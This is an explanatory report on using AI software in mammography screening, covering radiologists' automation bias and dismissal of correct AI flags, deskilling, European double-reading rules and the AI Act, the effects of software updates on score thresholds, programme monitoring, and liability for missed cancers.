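Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists in Strasbourg act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each mammogram, they saw the marks of a first reader, randomly assigned to be either AI software or one of five other radiologists. The table counts all 762 readings in which the first reader had missed a cancer, raised a false alarm or correctly flagged a cancer.

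| First reader | Readings | Second reader put it right or left it right | Second reader left it wrong or made it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 | 201 |
| Correctly flagged a cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |

The second readers caught 38% of the missed cancers and dismissed about half of the false alarms. All 13 of the correct flags they dismissed had come from the AI rather than a radiologist.

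These dismissals reduced the number of cancers found. As first readers, the AI and the radiologists were about equally sensitive (83.6% and 84.3%). But after the second reading, the teams that began with a radiologist had found 90.7% of the cancers, and those that began with the AI only 85.2%. That gap amounts to about 10 missed cancers, fewer than the 13 that the AI correctly flagged and the second readers dismissed. Radiologists at the Stockholm consensus meetings were similarly reluctant to recall women whom only the AI had flagged.

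The Strasbourg readers had no earlier mammograms to compare with, and a screening programme with their rates would recall about a fifth of all women. Their figures are therefore useful for comparing AI with human first readers, but not as estimates for a real programme. The paper's second author works for Hera-MI, which makes the software.

### Why cancer detection rose anyway

The experiments seem to conflict with results from actual screening. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, detection rose in Sweden, Denmark and Germany when radiologists used AI. Other reading experiments also found a benefit. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate overall with AI, and eye tracking showed that they spent more time on the areas with real lesions, according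 to RSNA. In a study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI raised sensitivity from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior trainees and from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior trainees. The consultants' rise from 68.5% to 70.5% could be due to chance.

Both sets of results can be true, because software that misses few cancers can help with many cancers and do harm on the few it misses. In the Stockholm study, the AI missed 18 of the 235 cancers that screening found. Both radiologists had flagged nine of these 18, and only one had flagged the other nine. A single radiologist reading without AI output, as those in the study did, would therefore have caught 13 or 14 of the 18.

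If seeing the AI's output had cut the number of AI-missed cancers the radiologist caught by 45%, the relative fall in the British experiment, the radiologist would have caught about seven of the 18. Adding the 217 cancers that the AI flagged gives 224, still more than the 216 that two radiologists found without AI. If the radiologist had caught none of the 18, the total would have been 217. The calculation assumes that consensus meetings would recall the same women, and it ignores cancers that nobody found.

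On these assumptions, automation bias as strong as in the experiment would make the remaining reader miss about six more cancers among 55,000 women, but the programme would still detect more cancers than before. A rise in detection therefore does not show that the reader is good at catching the software's mistakes. MASAI's main outcome could not settle this either, because missing cancers at the same rate would have added at most about six interval cancers to the 82 in its AI group, too few for the trial to detect.

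The most direct field evidence comes from the German PRAIM study. Among mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, the AI group's detection rate was 45% lower than the control group's, the same relative fall as in the eye-tracking experiment. The match is partly luck, since the German comparison was small and not randomised, but it makes the experiment's result harder to dismiss as an effect of laboratory conditions.

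The six cancers might matter more than six typical ones, because the software sometimes misses aggressive tumours, such as the triple-negative ones in the German study by Lehnen and colleagues. Software can also start missing more cancers, for example after a change of X-ray machine. If it missed 50 of the 235 cancers instead of 18, a reader who caught 75% of those 50 would leave 12 or 13 undetected, and one who caught 40% would leave 30.

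### Changing what the reader sees, and when

Programmes can change how readers see the AI's output, which may be part of why readers miss its mistakes. Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to do this, but the evidence for each is thin, and none of these studies directly compared one with another in a screening programme.

One safeguard is to have the radiologist read the mammogram before seeing the AI's output. MASAI did this for the software's marks, as Conti and colleagues describe, but not for the risk score, so the safeguard was only partial. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When their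 confidence changed but the rating did not, the main reason was trust in the AI. Reading first gives the programme a record of the radiologist's own verdict, but it does not stop the radiologist from abandoning a correct suspicion afterwards. It also means looking at some images twice, which uses up part of the time saved.

PRAIM's alerts avoided that risk because they appeared only after a radiologist had called a mammogram normal. Radiologists found 204 cancers after seeing them. The study can't show whether knowing that an alert would follow made radiologists less careful on the first look. If it did, the harm would be greatest for cancers that the software also missed, because no alert would appear for them. The same software tagged some mammograms as normal before anyone had read them, which weakens the benefit of holding back the alerts.

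Hiding the AI's verdict until the consensus meeting, as in Stockholm, goes further and keeps the two readings independent. The figure of 13 or 14 out of 18 comes from this kind of reading, so it is the best available estimate of how often a radiologist catches the AI's mistakes without seeing its output. Any bias then moves to the consensus meeting, where radiologists may dismiss the AI's correct flags.

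Hiding the score is harder in AI triage, because a radiologist who knows that only low-scoring mammograms go to a single reader can infer the score from the worklist. Cancers are also very rare on the low-scoring list, which makes them easier to miss. Mixing low-scoring and high-scoring mammograms in one list, without showing which is which, would deal with both problems. But it would lose the extra alertness on the high-risk list that the MASAI researchers hoped for.

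In Strasbourg, Sossavi and colleagues told the second readers in a randomly chosen half of cases whether the marks came from AI or from a radiologist. The readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. Readers seem to examine marks more critically if they know that software made them, which helps mainly against false alarms. They dismissed about as many of the AI's correct flags either way, seven when they knew the source and six when they didn't.

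Programmes could also show how reliable each AI result is likely to be. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results and making sure they feel responsible for their own decisions. At a conference in December 2026, Manisha Bahl, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, presented a display that sorts the AI's results into three zones: reliably positive, reliably negative, and uncertain, where radiologists should go by their own judgement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that average sensitivity was 95% with this display, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI.

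The gain is large, but the conditions were very different from those of screening. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers cleared showed cancer, compared with 0.2% in Southern Denmark. Specificity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the ways of reading, and Bahl said that larger studies were needed. The display can help only with missed cancers that the software places in the uncertain zone. If the software places a cancer in the reliably negative zone, the reader has even more reason than before to trust that result.

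Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which training did not stop wrong AI advice from misleading physicians. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little. It also used written cases instead of images.

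Taib and colleagues conclude instead that the software's threshold should be set to miss fewer cancers. Their readers coped well with false marks, so a programme might accept more of them in exchange. But median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, and the Strasbourg researchers suspect that too many false alarms make radiologists more likely to dismiss true ones.

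### Loss of skill

A reader who relies on AI for years might also become worse at reading without it, which researchers call deskilling. This would weaken the safeguard even if the AI's output stayed hidden, because a radiologist has to find the cancers that the AI misses without its help.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers' conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection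 in examinations without it.

Their caution was justified because the study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so a change in the season or in the patients could have contributed to the fall. For example, once a centre has AI, the patients whom doctors examine without it may differ from those examined before. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, told Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons to doubt that AI alone caused the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, a habit they could perhaps drop quickly.

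Nobody appears to have measured deskilling in mammography. Sánchez searched four research databases in July and August 2026, and the Polish study was the only direct evidence of deskilling he found in any branch of medicine. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, cites warnings that radiologists could become less familiar with normal images if AI took over reading them, but it cites no measurements. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* describes staff at a Swedish hospital who reported a high level of trust in their AI application, and says further study is needed on whether deskilling occurs in radiology.

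The risk that radiologists lose skill probably depends on how a programme uses AI. Radiologists in Stockholm read unaided until the consensus meeting, so they keep practising the skill they need to catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists get less of that practice where the software marks suspicious spots on the images. Every design also reduces the number of mammograms each radiologist reads, unless fewer radiologists share the work. Most readers in MASAI had been reading more than 5,000 a year, and a 44% cut would reduce 5,000 to 2,800.

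Programmes could keep up the number of mammograms each reader sees by using fewer readers, but trainees would then have less chance to learn. Wrong AI suggestions also swayed trainees the most in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Clauser, quoted by AuntMinnie, calls for particular care in training young radiologists and for research into how automation bias affects trainees.

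## Rules and monitoring when one reader remains

Most European guidance on how many people should read a screening mammogram is advisory, and recommendations on AI differ. The number of readers also affects how programmes detect errors. When two radiologists read every mammogram, a disagreement can reveal an error by either one. A programme with one radiologist and an AI system needs other ways to check their accuracy.

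### Who still requires two readers

The European Commission's guidelines, as of 10 July 2026, suggest double reading over single reading. They suggest using AI to support two readers, and suggest against replacing two readers with one reader supported by AI. Both AI recommendations are conditional, and the expert group behind them rates the evidence as very low certainty. According to the Commission's list of the group's meetings, the group decided on them in July 2023, before MASAI's full detection results or interval cancer results came out. The guidelines don't address AI triage separately.

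Italy adopted these recommendations at the end of 2025 and added one of its own. According to Bertolaccini and colleagues, the Italian panel suggests using AI triage to allocate each mammogram to one or two human readers, instead of having two people read every one. But the panel advises against simply replacing the second reader with AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. Italy's non-binding guidance therefore supports the Swedish MASAI design and opposes the one in routine use at Capio S:t Göran in Stockholm. Silvia Deandrea, who heads the Italian Mammography Screening Group, told the newspaper that many regions cannot yet invite women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, partly because they lack staff.

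The European Society of Breast Imaging does not specify a number of readers. In its recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues treat AI as an optional aid, whose findings a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report. They would reserve strong recommendations for products that have reached the last of the World Health Organization's four stages of evidence, which requires continuous monitoring after a product is on the market.

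Germany requires two human readers under the *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026), the cancer screening directive of the G-BA, the committee that decides what statutory health insurers cover. Two doctors must read each mammogram independently, without knowing each other's verdict and in different places or at different times. If they disagree, they meet the doctor in charge of the screening unit, who is responsible for the final decision. A draft amendment in the July 2026 text would lower the starting age from 50 to 45 but would not change the two-doctor rule.

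The PRAIM study complied with this rule because two doctors read every mammogram. A screening unit that used Vara's software as its second reader would break it, even though the software has a European certificate for that role. The certificate allows the company to sell the software for that purpose, but the programme's rules still apply. But the directive's section on reading does not mention software, so both doctors may see the same AI output, as they sometimes did in PRAIM.

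A German screening unit cannot change the two-reader rule by itself. The federal radiation protection office's review *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (BfS, 2025) lists three texts that govern the programme: a federal regulation permitting X-ray screening, the G-BA directive, and an annex to the contract between doctors and insurers. Outside the screening programme, the rules are looser. QuaMaDi, a German scheme for breast diagnosis in which a second radiologist checks each mammogram, has allowed AI to do the second reading since July 2025, according to the health insurer AOK (2025).

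In Sweden, Linköping has used AI triage since 2021 and Capio S:t Göran replaced one reader in 2023, so national rules have evidently allowed both. Danish guidelines prohibit only readings that involve no radiologist. The UK National Screening Committee published its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* in 2021, the same year as the sceptical review by Freeman and colleagues. Britain is now studying the question in the EDITH trial.

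### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs certification by an outside body. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

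Under the article, makers should also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in the trial Sánchez describes.

One paragraph of Article 14 requires two people, but it applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and not to medicine. With some exceptions, it forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This guards against acting on false matches, whereas the second reader of a mammogram is there mainly to find cancers that the first one missed.

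The Act therefore requires human oversight of mammography software but does not specify how many people must read each image. Hovda and colleagues doubt that it allows software to clear mammograms alone, but this is open to argument because the Act ties the degree of oversight to the risk and the context. The duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2024 text set them to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

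### What an update does to a fixed threshold

A programme that uses AI triage sets a score above which two people read a mammogram, but the software that produces the score keeps changing. Eisemann and colleagues report that during PRAIM's 20 months, Vara updated its product ten times, from version 1.0.5 to 2.6.2, and changed its AI models three times.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows how much performance can change with a new version. It compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with its successor, 2.1, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. Two radiologists had originally read each examination without AI.

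| Examinations given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| The 737 cancers found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| The 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| The 3,071 false positives | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

Under MASAI's triage rule, the newer version of the AI would send 5% more examinations to a second reader. The number of screen-detected cancers seen by only one reader would fall from 95 to 48. If no human read examinations scored 1 to 7, the programme would miss 10 of these cancers instead of 32.

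The newer version did worse on some cancers. It raised the scores of 58 screen-detected cancers to 10 but lowered 11 from 10, and both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 23 moved up to 10 and 24 moved down from it, so the total scoring 10 barely changed. The newer version was also no better at detecting cancers the radiologists had missed. Mostly, it agreed with them more often on the cancers they had found, although only one of the two radiologists had seen anything suspicious in 23 of the 58 that moved up.

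The same score can also cover a different share of women after an update. Version 1.7 gave a score of 1 to 14,347 examinations, and version 2.1 to only 10,563. If a programme let the software alone clear examinations with a score of 1, it would clear about a quarter fewer after the update, even though the programme's rule had not changed.

Some products give a raw score, and the programme chooses the cut-off. Suppose a programme flags every mammogram that scores above 40 out of 100, and a new version gives every mammogram a slightly lower score. The new version may rank the mammograms better and still flag fewer cancers, because some cancers that scored 42 now score 38. The programme has to set the cut-off again for each version, using stored mammograms with known outcomes.

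Vara set the software's thresholds for the PRAIM study on stored German examinations, aiming to tag about 60% of women's mammograms as normal. In the study the software tagged 56.7%, about 15,000 fewer women than intended. The gap was harmless because two radiologists read every mammogram. If nobody read the tagged mammograms, tagging more than intended would leave more women without a human reader than planned.

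### Why one reader cannot see the change

Software can also get worse without an update. A radiologist judges one woman's images at a time and may notice a single bad mistake, but a gradual rise in the number of its mistakes is much harder to notice.

A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will come across about 30 screen-detectable cancers. At the rate measured in Stockholm, the software would miss two or three of them. If the radiologist catches three quarters of those, he or she will find about two cancers a year that the software missed. If the software's miss rate doubled, the radiologist would find three or four, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, the same doubling would raise the number of cancers missed by the software but caught by radiologists from about 35 to about 70. That is far more than chance would explain,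 but the programme would notice it only if somebody recorded and added up the cases.

Sánchez describes a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose poor performance went unnoticed in routine use. When researchers tested it independently, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He notes that a doctor at the bedside can spot an obvious contradiction but not a slow decline across thousands of patients.

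### Checks on the whole programme

Several checks could take over part of the second reader's role. Screening programmes already use some of them, while others have only been studied or proposed.

| Check | Where it stands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and detection rates | Routine in Denmark and Germany | Slow to show small changes |
| Interval cancers | Routine in Denmark; Germany matches screening data with cancer registers | Results come two years or more later |
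| Share of mammograms at each AI score | Vara monitored the AI's output live during PRAIM | Shows a change but not whether it does harm |
| Record of which reader flagged what | Researchers kept one in Stockholm and in PRAIM | Leaves out cancers that nobody flagged |
| Old and new software on the same images | Done in Norwegian research | Depends on what past readers found |
| Second human reading of a random sample | An idea; no programme appears to have adopted it | Finds very few cancers |

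Schiaffino and colleagues recommend tracking recalls, biopsies and detection wherever AI is in use. These figures are easy to collect, but cancers are so rare that a change in detection takes a long time to show. A programme expects to find about 60 cancers among 10,000 women, and chance can move that number by 15. A programme would need to screen roughly 100,000 women to distinguish a 10% fall in detection from chance.

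Monitoring the AI scores gives a much earlier warning because it doesn't require waiting for diagnoses. When the share of mammograms with the top score changes from 10.1% to 10.7%, as it did between the two Norwegian versions, the difference begins to stand out from random variation after about 10,000 mammograms, which the Capital Region of Denmark reads in about two months. In PRAIM, the company that sold the software did the monitoring, but a programme that removes a reader has good reason to monitor the software independently.

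By the time interval cancer results are available, a programme may no longer use the software that was evaluated, as has happened in the Capital Region. Programmes can partly address this by keeping the original mammograms and running the new version on them, as the MASAI researchers intend to do.

From January 2027, women in Germany will also be able to object to the use of their data for quality assurance and for matching with cancer registers (G-BA, *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie*, 2025). If many did so, the counts of missed cancers would become less complete.

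Having a second person read a random sample of mammograms would find few missed cancers. In Stockholm, eight cancers among 55,581 women, or one in about 7,000, were flagged by the second radiologist alone. At the Norwegian median speed, a second reading of 10,000 mammograms would take some 70 hours and find one or two cancers. At the Stockholm rate, the second reader would also flag about 185 mammograms that the first had not, most of them false alarms, though a change in that number could show that the first reader's habits were shifting. Sampling mammograms scored 8 or 9, in the upper middle of the risk scale, would find more cancers, one for every 1,700 mammograms if MASAI's lone readers missed one cancer in nine.

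Recording disagreements takes less work because the radiologists have already read the mammograms. The Stockholm researchers could compare cases flagged only by a radiologist with those flagged only by the AI only because they had stored every verdict separately. In a routine programme, a rise in the number of cancers flagged by the radiologist alone would be a sign that the software was getting worse. A fall in the share of AI flags that the consensus meeting accepts could mean that the software was raising more false alarms or that radiologists had stopped taking it seriously. Knowing why radiologists overruled the software would help distinguish these explanations, but the European Society of Breast Imaging does not ask them to record their reasons.

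### Checks on the lone reader

Programmes also have to check the radiologist. The G-BA requires German readers to read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year. Readers must also assess a set of test cases every year, and they lose their licence if they show serious failings twice. An outside body reviews each screening unit every 30 months. The sections of the G-BA rules on reading and quality assurance contain no equivalent test for software.

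German readers also receive figures on their false positives and false negatives every six months. These compare a reader's decisions with the final result of each woman's screening, so a miss counts only if somebody else flagged the mammogram and doctors then confirmed a cancer. If AI replaced the other reader, the radiologist's recorded misses would include only cancers that the AI had flagged. If the AI began to miss more cancers, fewer of the radiologist's misses would be recorded, and the radiologist's figures would appear to improve.

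Radiologists could also find it harder to meet minimum reading numbers. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that each reads between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, although the evidence for these limits is of very low certainty. More than three million German women have a screening mammogram each year. Reading each mammogram twice allows at most about 1,200 radiologists to reach 5,000 readings a year, and reading each once would halve that number. A programme would have to keep fewer readers or accept readers with less practice.

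Few rules are written specifically for lone readers, though examples include MASAI's two-year minimum and the Capital Region's restriction to senior radiologists. The German directive lets first-year readers read images from as few as 3,000 women a year under supervision, which works because a second doctor reads the same images. A programme with one reader would probably have to bar these beginners from reading alone and find another way to train them.

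### Who answers for a cancer that both missed

Suppose a radiologist and the software both clear a mammogram, and the woman finds a cancerous lump a year later. Missing a cancer is not necessarily negligent, since many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight. A court would normally ask whether a competent radiologist should have seen this one, and an expert who already knows the diagnosis may find a faint shadow more obvious than it was to the original reader.

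In German double reading, the responsible people are easy to identify. Two doctors read the images, and the doctor in charge of the screening unit answers for the woman's result. Sánchez contrasts this kind of personal responsibility with the use of AI, where responsibility is spread across the developers, the organisations that introduce the system and the people who use it. In the example, the manufacturer trained the software and released the latest version, the programme chose the threshold and decided that one reader was enough, and the radiologist signed the report.

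Capio S:t Göran says its AI makes no diagnoses or decisions, so the radiologist is the only decision-maker when both clear a mammogram and no discussion follows. That could be hard on the radiologist. Under MASAI's rule, the 11 Norwegian cancers whose scores fell with the new software version would each have had one reader instead of two. If that reader had missed the cancer, the software update would have removed a colleague who might have caught the error.

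The manufacturer may also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers defects caused by updates under the manufacturer's control. A patient would still have to show that the software was defective. One missed cancer would hardly be enough, since every such product misses some, but a version that performed clearly worse than its predecessor would make a stronger case. The monitoring records would then also be evidence of the programme's own conduct, because they would show whether it had noticed the decline and how it responded.

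A disagreement between the radiologist and the software leaves a clearer record than a cancer that both missed. MASAI's radiologists did not recall most of the women whose mammograms the software had rated as extra high risk. If one of these women later had a cancer at the spot the software had marked, her file would show that a radiologist had overruled it. Radiologists who worry about this may recall more women than they think necessary. Writing a short reason for overruling the software would give them some protection, and it would take little time if the programme asked for it only at the highest scores.

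Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading may replace double reading, and want the legal implications examined as part of that work.
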